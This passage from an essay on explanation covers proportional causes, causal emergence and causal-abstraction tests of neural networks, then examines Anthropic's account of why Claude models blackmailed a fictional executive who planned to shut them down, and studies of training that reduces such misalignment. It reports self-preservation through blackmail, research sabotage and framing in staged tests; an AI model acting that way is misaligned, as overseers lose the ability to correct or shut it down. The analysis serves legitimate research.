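| What the explanation cites | Versions in which the ball ends at the bottom | Delivery | Cost (bits) | Delivery per bit |
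|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody put the ball somewhere inside the rim | 990 | 390 | 1 | 390 |
| Somebody put the ball at one exact spot inside the rim | 991 | 391 | 11 | 36 |

Giving the ball's exact starting point makes the explanation slightly more reliable but requires eleven times as much information. "Somewhere inside the rim" is therefore the better explanation. It works because the bowl's shape brings the ball to the same place from almost anywhere. Franklin-Hall thinks such robust processes are common in biology, which is why biologists can explain a lot with little detail.

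However, a ratio can favour an explanation that barely explains anything. Suppose "somebody put the ball near the bowl" contains only 0.1 bits of information and raises the count from 600 to 650. It then delivers 500 per bit, a higher ratio than either explanation in the table. A different way of weighing delivery against information might avoid this, and Franklin-Hall allows that there may be several. She also accepts that two of the settings are conventional: how far back the altered versions begin to differ from what happened, and how many alterations they may contain. These settings reflect how far scientists choose to look. Bhogal adds that the account doesn't explain why we should favour explanations that contain less information. So the account matches scientific practice well, but the superiority it gives to coarse explanations depends partly on people's choices.

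### Paying for detail

David Kinney, replying to Franklin-Hall, thinks it is a mistake to search for a ranking of explanations that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Franklin-Hall had called such a ranking "a kind of Holy Grail".

His argument begins with causes that only change probabilities. Philosophers had hoped that proportionality would favour abstract causes, as it seems to when "red" beats "scarlet". Kinney (2019), in *On the explanatory depth and pragmatic value of coarse-grained, probabilistic, causal explanations*, argues that this is not generally true of probabilistic causes. To see why, we need a measure of proportionality. *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* uses one that Pocheville, Griffiths and Stotz proposed in 2017, based on *mutual information*. This is the average amount by which learning the value of the cause C reduces our uncertainty about the effect E:

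I(C; E) = H(E) − the average of H(E | c) over the values c that we might set

Here H is the uncertainty in bits, the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.

Merging two values of a cause can never increase its mutual information with the effect. It leaves the information unchanged only if both values give the effect the same probabilities. Sophie the pigeon pecks at every shade of red, so merging the shades loses no information. But if every extra cigarette slightly raises the risk of cancer, merging different numbers of cigarettes always loses some information, so the most proportional variable is the most detailed one.

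Kinney instead asks what the detail is worth to someone making a decision. In his example, Smith sells life insurance. Suppose half of the applicants don't smoke, a quarter smoke lightly and a quarter heavily. A policy earns £1,000 if the customer never develops lung cancer and loses £9,000 if they do, so Smith should sell only when the risk is below 10 per cent. We can compare two sets of invented risks.

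| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk for non-smokers, light smokers and heavy smokers | 1%, 12%, 20% | 1%, 8%, 24% |
| Mutual information, "smoker or not" | 0.062 bits | 0.062 bits |
| Mutual information, with the amount smoked | 0.066 bits | 0.080 bits |
| Value to Smith of "smoker or not" | £300 | £300 |
| Value to Smith of the amount smoked | £300 | £350 |

The average risk is 8.5 per cent, so if Smith knows nothing about the applicants, she sells to everyone and expects to earn £150 from each. If she knows who smokes, she sells only to non-smokers, at an expected profit of £900 each, which averages £450 over all applicants. Knowing who smokes is therefore worth £300 per applicant. In case A, also knowing the amount smoked wouldn't change any of her decisions, so it is worth nothing extra. In case B, she would also sell to light smokers, at an expected profit of £200 each. They make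 up a quarter of the applicants, so knowing the amount adds £50 per applicant.

The amount smoked is the more proportional cause in both cases. But on Kinney's measure, an explanation has the right amount of detail for a person if it includes everything that person would pay to know and nothing they regard as worthless. By this measure, Smith should explain a customer's cancer by saying that he smoked in case A, and by saying how much he smoked in case B. A coarse explanation can therefore be better than a detailed one, but only for a particular person making a particular decision.

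Woodward found much of *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* plausible but asked what a general theory could add. We could look for a reason if everyone balanced detail against simplicity in much the same way, but if everyone did it differently, we might be able to say little more than that. In a later paper, *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Tania Lombrozo take a first step toward an answer by predicting that people prefer the most compressed causal model, all else being equal.

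Another difficulty is that an explanation may need facts that a decision does not. Once a smoker has died of lung cancer and the insurer has paid, Smith has nothing left to decide about him, so she might pay nothing to learn whether he smoked. His smoking would still explain his death. Kinney's measure works best when people want an explanation in order to act, as doctors and insurers usually do. He grants that scientists also seek detail just to learn how the world works.

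### Causal emergence

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel claims that a coarse description can contain more causal information than the detailed description it comes from. In a theory that he and his colleagues introduced in 2013, *causal emergence* occurs when a coarse description of a system has more *effective information* than the detailed one. To calculate effective information, we set the system to each of its states with equal probability and find the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows.

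Consider a system with four states. From states 1, 2 and 3, it moves to state 1, 2 or 3 with a probability of 1/3 each. From state 4, it always stays in state 4. The detailed description uses all four states. The coarse one has only two, "in 1–3" and "in 4", and the system never leaves either.

With four equally likely interventions, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so our uncertainty about it is 2 bits. If we know that we set the system to state 4, no uncertainty remains. If we set it to one of the other three, log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits remain. The effective information is

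2 − (3/4 × 1.585) ≈ 0.81 bits

The coarse description has 1 bit of uncertainty beforehand and none afterwards, so its effective information is 1 bit. Discarding detail appears to have added 0.19 bits.

But the two calculations used different interventions. The first put the system in state 4 a quarter of the time, and the second did so half the time. We can repeat each calculation with the other's interventions.

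| Description | How often we set each state | Uncertainty before | Uncertainty after | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | 1/4 each | 2.00 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| Two states | 1/2 each | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Four states | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2 | 1.79 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Two states | 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

The two descriptions score the same when the interventions are the same, so the whole gain came from setting state 4 more often. In general, merging states can't increase mutual information while the interventions stay fixed, so a coarse description can score higher only if the interventions change.

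Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, make the related criticism that the investigator adds the equal probabilities, which may have nothing to do with the system. To set a coarse state, Hoel's theory also averages equally over all the detailed states inside it. For a thermostat set to 80°F, this means averaging over every way the molecules could have the corresponding average energy, including very uneven distributions of energy.

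The averaging can hide an ambiguous manipulation, as it did with total cholesterol. Suppose that state 1 in the four-state system now leads to state 4 with a probability of 1/5 and otherwise to states 1–3 at random. The detailed description scores 0.70 bits and the two-state description 0.82, more than any other grouping. Setting the system to "in 1–3" under Hoel's rule gives it a 1 in 15 chance of moving to state 4, but the true chance is 1 in 5 from state 1 and zero from states 2 and 3. The highest-scoring description therefore merges states that have different effects. Eberhardt and Lee discuss an eight-state example of Hoel's own in which this happens, although there the merged states differ only in how they lead to one another. They also show that, in Hoel's theory, merging states and then dropping a variable can give a different result from dropping the variable first.

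The averaging would make more sense if it described an investigator who doesn't know which detailed state an intervention will produce. *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (Dewhurst, 2020) questions whether effective information shows anything genuinely causal or emergent, and concludes that it supports emergence only in an epistemic sense, concerning what we can know about a system. In *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts that he could find little in one of Hoel's essays that an orthodox reductionist would dispute.

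Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, acknowledges that critics objected to the equal probabilities, and also faults the original theory for identifying only one scale as causally important. The revised theory starts from a cause's *sufficiency*, which is how reliably it produces its effect, and its *necessity*, which is how unlikely the effect would be without it. Hoel generalises these into measures that run from 0 to 1, combines them into a single score, and tracks the score as states are merged step by step. Hoel then credits each scale with the increase it adds to the score.

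In the original four-state system, the detailed description scores 0.41. Merging states 1 and 2 raises the score to 0.58, and adding state 3 to the group raises it to 1. The three-state description therefore adds 0.17, and the two-state description adds a further 0.42. Measuring what each description adds improves on the first version because it allows a system to have several important scales.

Hoel's calculations still give the states at each scale equal probability, on the ground that all of them should count equally as possible interventions. This time, though, using the same interventions at both scales doesn't remove the gain. If we set state 4 half the time, the detailed description scores 0.5 and the coarse one scores 1, because this version of the score divides the mutual information by the maximum possible for the number of states, which is 2 bits for four states and 1 bit for two.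 The detailed description scores lower because nobody can predict which of states 1, 2 and 3 will come next, while the coarse description doesn't distinguish those states. The two scores therefore measure success at different tasks. If we ask only whether the system will be in state 4 at the next step, both descriptions give the right answer every time.

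## Testing a high-level description of a neural network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies numbers from the previous layer by the model's weights, adds them up and uses the sum to compute the number it passes on, called its *activation*.

Suppose somebody claims that a network adds three numbers in two steps that a person could follow. This description replaces many activations with a few coarse-grained variables, such as "the sum so far". *Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether the description is true by intervening on the activations, which researchers can read and set exactly.

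### Intervening and translating

The test compares two causal models. The low-level model, L, is the network with all its activations, and the high-level model, H, has only a few variables. Two maps connect them:

- τ translates each state of L into values for the variables of H. Many states of the network usually translate into the same values.
- ω translates each intervention on L into an intervention on H.

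H is an abstraction of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the simple model.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) credits this condition to a 2017 paper by Rubenstein and colleagues, who called it an exact transformation. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that the condition alone doesn't specify where in the network each high-level variable is. In 2019, Beckers and Halpern introduced a stricter version, *constructive abstraction*, that does. It requires each high-level variable to have its own group of low-level variables. The groups can't overlap, and some low-level variables may belong to no group.

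The total weight in a lift passes the test, but total cholesterol fails because setting it to medium is an ambiguous manipulation. Two diets can produce the same medium total but different results, so a model containing only the total cannot match both.

### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the idea to networks and explained it with arithmetic. A network receives three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y at a certain location, meaning a particular set of neurons, and then adds z. To test this, we:

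1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3). It outputs 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activations at the location. If the hypothesis is correct, they stand for 9.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, but overwrite the activations at the location with the recorded ones.
4. Compare the output with the prediction of the simple model, which is 9 + 3 = 12.

This is an *interchange intervention*, which sets a variable to the value it would have had for another input. We don't need to know how the network encodes the number 9, because we copy the activations from a run in which the partial sum should have been 9.

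An output of 12 supports the hypothesis but isn't enough to confirm it. Each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3), so replacing any two of them raises the total by 6. A second swap, with activations from (4, 0, 9), can show which two were replaced because each pair gives a different total.

| What the location contributes to the output | Output after the swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after the swap from (4, 0, 9) |
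|---|---|---|
| x + y | 12 | 7 |
| y + z | 12 | 10 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 |
| x only | 9 | 9 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 13 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

If an input is three whole numbers from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. If the network's output and the contents of the location that is supposed to hold z both match the predictions for every pair, the simple model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

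### What a score below 100 per cent means

Trained networks rarely match a simple model on every swap, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction.

An intermediate IIA is easy to misread as evidence that a location holds the tested variable with some noise. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether statements of the form "(A and B) or C" were true, and it was right 99.7 per cent of the time. When they tested whether a certain location held the final answer, the IIA was about 78 per cent.

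Suppose instead that the location holds only C. A, B and C are each true half the time, so "A and B" is true for a quarter of inputs. After a swap, the network combines its own "A and B" with the other input's C, but the hypothesis predicts the other input's whole answer.

| "A and B" in the two inputs | Share of pairs | Swaps that match |
|---|---|---|
| False in both | 9/16 | 100% |
| True in both | 1/16 | 100% |
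| True in only one | 6/16 | 50% |

The overall score would be 10/16 + (6/16 × 1/2), or about 81 per cent, close to what Li and colleagues measured. Even a location that contributed nothing would score 53 per cent, because two random inputs often have the same answer. So a location can score around 80 per cent while leaving out a whole branch of the calculation.

Li and colleagues discovered this by sorting the inputs into groups so that nearly all swaps within a group matched. The groups differed in whether "A and B" was true. When they added "A and B" to the simple model as a separate variable, they found another location that matched it almost perfectly.

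A score of 78 per cent means that the description correctly predicts the results of about 78 per cent of such swaps, on inputs like the ones tested. If we also find a set of inputs within which every swap matches the prediction, we can say that the description is true of the network on that set. But we can't conclude from the score that the network "mostly" follows the description, because the failures may all come from one kind of input.

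Geiger, Lu and colleagues made this limited kind of claim about BERT, an early language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and it reached 88 per cent accuracy on a difficult test. They hypothesised that it compares matching phrases, such as the objects of the two sentences, and uses the results to reach its answer. They took 1,000 examples, tried swaps between all million ordered pairs, and looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the answer the hypothesis predicted. To exclude locations that do nothing, they required at least one swap in the set to change the answer. They found a substantial set for nearly every kind of phrase in BERT. The sets were much smaller for a simpler network that got 46 per cent on the test.

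Both teams used only inputs that the network had answered correctly, so their results don't cover its mistakes. A description that fits imperfectly may still be the best way to explain a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that compares pairs of objects and treats one unequal pair as equal. A description that included this exception would fit perfectly, but the simpler description lets us say that the network misrepresents the pair, which helps explain its wrong answer.

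IIA compares only the final outputs, as *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) notes, so a description can score 100 per cent and still be wrong about a variable in between. For this reason, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) denies that a perfect score establishes causal abstraction in general. A perfect match can also be uninformative. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) observes that any part of a network is a perfect description of itself, although not a very useful one.

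### Information that the network doesn't use

An older method, *probing*, needs no interventions. Researchers train a small model, the probe, to predict a property of the input from the activations at one location. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the property. But the network may not use that information, just as a barometer reading carries information about a storm without helping to cause it.

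Geiger, Lu and colleagues prove the point with a network of three neurons. For an input (x, y, z), the neurons compute:

- neuron 1: x + y
- neuron 2: x + y + z
- neuron 3: z

The output copies neuron 2 and doesn't depend on the other neurons. A probe will still recover x + y perfectly from neuron 1 and z perfectly from neuron 3, which could mislead someone into thinking that the network adds x and y, stores z, and then combines them. An interchange intervention shows that neuron 1 doesn't affect the output. For the input (1, 2, 3), replacing the value of neuron 1 with its value for (4, 5, 6) changes it from 3 to 9, but the output stays at 6 instead of rising to 12.

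The same thing happened in BERT. Probes recovered the relation between the two object phrases from nearly every location tested, but swaps revealed only a few locations where the network used it.

A second problem is that a powerful enough probe may work out the property for itself. Its success may then reflect its own power more than what the network represents, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) explains. One remedy is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did this for the object phrases, and the overall pattern of results didn't change. The correction shows how much the probe could have memorised, but not whether the network uses the information.

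### Variables that share neurons

In the examples so far, each high-level variable had its own neurons, but this is rarely true of trained networks. Suppose a network uses two quantities, p and q, and one neuron's activation is p + q while another's is p − q. Then p is half the sum of the two activations, and neither neuron represents it alone.

We can still swap p alone. Say p = 3 and q = 1, so the activations are 4 and 2. If p is 5 on another input, we can swap in that value and keep q at 1 by setting the activations to 6 and 4. Both neurons change, although we have intervened on only one high-level variable.

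Researchers don't know in advance which combination of neurons to use. A method called *distributed alignment search* finds one by training, without changing the network. It rotates the space of activations, swaps part of the rotated space, rotates back, and adjusts the rotation until the outputs match the simple model's predictions as often as possible. According to *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2023 that the method works on large language models.

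Allowing a rotation makes a large difference for some tasks. In one, which psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees, the subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The obvious method is to compare the objects in each pair and then compare the two results. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers could not match this method to any groups of neurons in a network trained on the task, but succeeded once they allowed a rotation.

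A rotation is a *linear* map, meaning it only adds activations together in fixed proportions. Many researchers expect networks to represent concepts linearly, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it.

### Maps that can match anything

If any map is allowed, the test loses its force. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that some map will then match any algorithm to any network, given five conditions:

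- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has at least one state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The match covers interventions that set variables to values they could take for some input, which are the ones researchers use in practice.

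Since every layer preserves the whole input, an unrestricted map can compute from the activations whatever values the algorithm's variables should have. After a swap, it can calculate the algorithm's answer and set the activations so that the network gives the same answer. The map then performs the computation that we wanted to attribute to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tried to match first determines the order of the names and then picks one accordingly. The language models had between 31 million and 410 million weights, and only the larger ones ever learn the task. With flexible non-linear maps, they reached an IIA of 100 per cent even on untrained models with random weights.

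This result doesn't follow from the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is more worrying in practice because a trained map can pass the test on a network that cannot do what the algorithm describes. Linear maps gave more sensible results. On the largest model, their scores came close to perfect only at roughly the point in training when the model learned the task. But their scores were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the computation.

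Other results suggest that the problem has limits. For the task with two pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues also tried an implausible algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. The IIA stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map they used, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. They think their maps were not flexible enough. When they tested a map for the sentence task on names that hadn't appeared in its training, the IIA was low.

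### Whether a match helps to predict anything new

Hilary Putnam and John Searle had used similar arguments decades earlier against simple definitions of when a physical system carries out a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard reply to the new version by separating the question of whether a network implements an algorithm from the question of whether the algorithm explains what the network does.

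They largely accept the result about implementation. If a map exists, someone could in principle use it to control the network through the algorithm's variables, and they think this is enough for implementation in a minimal sense. An interventionist ties explanation to control and to what would happen if things were different, and so has little reason to object to a map merely because it is complicated.

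They ask more of an explanation than a perfect match. That might be all we could demand if we wanted to explain only one fixed list of inputs and outputs, but we nearly always want to know what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, or after further training. If we know that a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by the obvious method, we can predict that the child will also succeed with arrows. A map contrived to fit the known cases gives us no reason to make such a prediction.

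They cite evidence that simpler maps do support such predictions. In 2025, Huang and colleagues located variables with linear maps and used the variables to predict how models would behave on variants of a task. If the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, for example, a variant might give the price in Turkish lira.

This is a good reply, and the failure on new names supports it. That failure also shows that researchers should test a map on new inputs that differ in some way the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as names or currency. Testing on new inputs of the same kind isn't enough, because the maps for the random networks passed that test.

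The reply leaves open which maps to allow, however. Geiger, Harding and Icard want maps that reflect how the network itself works, and expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks. Linear maps are a reasonable starting point for language models; when they wrote, they knew of no pretrained large language model with a causal variable that needed a non-linear map. But small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do have such variables, which a researcher using only linear maps would miss. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case, and they have no principled rule for balancing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

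### Several descriptions that pass

Even strict maps can leave us with more than one description. Suppose that a network stores x, y and z in three separate neurons and then adds all three in a single step. Consider two hypotheses about it:

- It computes x + y and then adds z. We test this by swapping the first two neurons together.
- It computes y + z and then adds x. We test this by swapping the last two neurons together.

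When activations from a run on (4, 0, 9) replace those in a run on (1, 2, 3), the two hypotheses predict outputs of 7 and 10 for their respective swaps, and the network produces those outputs. Both hypotheses also predict the result of every other swap correctly. Neither needs a rotation, and both hold for untested inputs, so the remedies for contrived maps don't help here.

Both descriptions are correct about what the output depends on. Once x + y is fixed, the output does not depend on how the total is divided between x and y, and the same is true of y + z. But this does not show that the network computes either sum first. To support the claim that it computes x + y first, we would need to find a later layer in which x + y was available but x and y separately were not.

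Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured how often more than one high-level description fits the same network, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute this, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network, including some for each algorithm.

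They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behavior on their own. The same network contained 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect match. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four tasks.

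These networks are tiny and their tasks are simple, so the numbers don't carry over to language models, but more recent work suggests that language models have the same problem to some extent. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined pretrained language models from three families by testing every subset of the neurons that a researcher would report as responsible for an answer. Alternative groups of neurons were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

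Sometimes a network has several descriptions because it does several things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reviews evidence that networks can run more than one algorithm for the same task in parallel. An explanation of such a network that cites only one algorithm is incomplete. In other cases, the circuits include different neurons but carry out the same computation, so the choice between them matters less. Researchers have to check which case applies. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), for example, turned out not to be interchangeable.

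Intervening on the parts of a network that a description leaves out can eliminate some candidates. Leaving a part out implies that it makes no difference, but the usual swaps don't test this. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues built ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, along with altered versions in which the explanation was wrong, and compared more than thirty ways of scoring an explanation. Only causal measures that also intervened on the omitted variables reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones. Their own measure does this and also samples different detailed states that share a high-level value, so it can detect ambiguous manipulation. It sometimes needed as few as 30 interventions. But it was designed to reject wrong explanations, and it can't choose between two that are both right, such as those of the network that adds three numbers in one step.

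Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't always help either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network with two equally simple explanations that are mirror images of each other, so simplicity gives no reason to choose one over the other.

How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Any description that reliably predicts or controls the network's output is enough if that is the only goal. But claiming to have found *the* algorithm that a network runs requires evidence against the alternatives, which a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't provide.

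## Explaining a model's behaviour by what it was trained on

In 2025, Anthropic put AI models from several developers through staged dilemmas. In the best-known one, a model that handles a fictional company's email discovers that an executive is about to shut it down, and that the same executive is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. In May 2026 Anthropic explained why, and the explanation soon existed in several versions:

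- In a public summary, Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail to the pretrained model, which post-training had failed to correct.
- In the longer technical version, Kutasov and colleagues added that the model had most likely learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.
- On X, Anthropic named "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" as the original source.
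- News headlines narrowed this to fiction. Examples are Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), which quotes the post on X, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

These versions differ in grain, as "coloured", "red" and "scarlet" did for Sophie the pigeon. Some pretraining text is about AI, some of that portrays AI as dangerous, and some of that is fiction. An experiment can support the broadest claim without supporting the narrowest.

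### Three hypotheses about the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues started with three hypotheses about the Claude 4 models:

1. The training that was supposed to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged this kind of behavior.
2. Some other part of post-training, such as training in skills, had generalised badly.
3. The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

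They now think the third is largely right. Almost all of the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, while in the blackmail test the model works alone and uses tools such as email.

If post-training had been producing the blackmail, more post-training should have made the problem worse. When Kutasov and colleagues reran a small version of post-training on a smaller model, the misalignment rate instead fell slightly and then levelled off. This counts against the first hypothesis but is much weaker evidence against the second, because the rerun concentrated on alignment data, and any harmful effect of training in skills would have come from other data.

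A test of Claude Sonnet 4 provides some evidence for the third hypothesis. In a scenario where an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety training seems to have improved the Claude character more than the model's general idea of how an AI acts. But the rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude, and the experiment provides no evidence about where the general idea came from.

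Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change that general idea. They took a *base model*, which has gone through pretraining but not post-training, and trained it first on documents that a language model had written, then on a small set of ordinary chats. They trained a comparison model on the chats alone. Some of the documents were stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. With 14 million tokens of these stories, the misalignment rate fell significantly, although the stories were not about blackmail.

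A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories in which an AI sets boundaries, stays calm and copes well with self-criticism reduced misalignment rates by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The benefits of the constitution documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories matters, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked.

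### What the added stories leave open

None of the experiments in this research pretrained a model without the science fiction. They added good examples to models that had already learned from the bad ones, and that remedy can work even if the science fiction didn't cause the problem.

In *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* (2026), Simon Lermen criticises Anthropic for promoting "hyperstition", the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. He offers two other explanations that fit the same results:

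- The model had read many stories in which one person blackmails another, and it cast itself as the disgruntled employee. The affair and the threatened shutdown are plot devices that invite this.
- Reinforcement learning had given the model a weak drive for power, and blackmail looked like a way to get it.

In either case, a large dose of stories about well-behaved AIs might have overwhelmed the tendency.

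Commenters who disagreed with Lermen pointed out that the added stories changed the model's behaviour even after further training. What a model learns to expect of AIs therefore affects how it behaves, and it could plausibly learn those expectations from fictional villains. This is a fair defence of the claim about pretraining, but it does little to show that the model learned to blackmail from stories about AI rather than stories about people, since it could have learned from either.

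*Story Imprinting* (2026) suggests that stories about humans may matter too. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a model on stories about helpers who give useful advice until somebody insults them, and harmful advice afterwards. When a user asked about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, the model first gave cautious advice, but after a rude reply it recommended bypassing the breaker. The fine-tuning was concentrated on these stories, so the result doesn't show that ordinary stories of human blackmail had the same effect in pretraining. But "fiction about AI" may be too narrow a variable if assistants also absorb traits from human characters who resemble them.

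Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by pretraining one model without stories of rebellious AIs and another without stories of human blackmail, then giving both the same post-training.

Some of the public reaction was about blame more than causes. Futurism's *Blame Game* accused Anthropic of faulting the internet. Lermen argues that even if the explanation were correct, a company that trained a dangerous AI on such stories would be responsible, not the writers. The hypothesis Anthropic settled on cites both what the model learned from the internet and what Anthropic's own safety training left out, but the headlines omitted the second cause.

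### Examples that look the same in a count

Kutasov and colleagues had much more control over Claude's safety training than over the internet text it was trained on. They generated tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the tests, had Claude respond, and kept only transcripts in which the assistant did not take the chance to misbehave. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of these. Its average misalignment rate across three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22 to 15 per cent.

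Next, they gave the model extra instructions while it wrote its responses, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. The assistant in the transcripts still refused every time, but it was now more likely to discuss its values and ethics when refusing. The best version of this dataset reduced the rate to about 3 per cent.

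The two datasets use the same kind of scenario and are equal by a count of aligned examples. When the researchers repeated some of the measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts in every dataset, the results were similar to the original ones. "Fine-tune on 8,000 refusals" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, like setting total cholesterol to medium, because its effect depends on which refusals are used.

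| Fine-tuning data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Average misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Refusals chosen from ordinary responses, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Refusals with fuller ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas, without the final rewrite | 19% |

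In the advice conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only advises, so this data is much less like the tests. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution better. Without that step, training on conversations about the same kinds of problem removed very little of the misalignment.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in the training data matter more than the actions. The results fit that conclusion, although the rewriting may also have changed the length and style of the responses. They also say they cannot fully explain why several of their methods work. "Examples with good reasoning" is itself a coarse description, and it may cover responses with different effects.

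Another of their changes would not show up in a count either. They took safety training made up of ordinary chats and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of software tools, which were no use for the task. The users' requests stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the tests.

These figures can't be compared with the fall from 65 to 19 per cent, which was for blackmail alone and came from a different training set-up. But every model in the table had the same pretraining, including the science fiction, and their rates ranged from 22 per cent to about 1 per cent. So what Sonnet 4 had learned about AI from the internet was not enough to keep the rate high once the safety training improved.

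### Pretraining with and without text about AI

A direct test has to change the pretraining text. Alex Turner suggested in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* (2025) that writing about misaligned AI might make AI misaligned. The discussion of that post raised the idea of testing this by mixing such writing into pretraining data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues did so in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), using models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

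They tested the models on 4,174 questions. Each question describes a situation and offers an AI two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or to the AI's own values.

For 2,671 of the questions, Tice and colleagues had language models write thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations, in formats such as research papers, news articles, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. The AI behaves well in one set of documents and badly in the other. The remaining 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect extends to new situations.

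| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered to remove text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The aligned text had by far the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions. The misaligned text raised the rate by six points on the questions it was written for but did not raise it on the others.

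A model that answers at random would score 50 per cent. A model that always picks the first option would too, because each question appears in both orders. The unfiltered model's 45 per cent is therefore close to the score from guessing, and 51 per cent is not evidence that a model prefers misbehavior.

Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once, because each run cost about $35,000. Their reported margins of error of one or two points reflect changes in the wording and order of the questions, but not random variation between training runs. That variation is unlikely to explain a fall from 45 to 9 per cent, but it could explain a rise from 45 to 51.

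### All text about AI, its tone, or fiction

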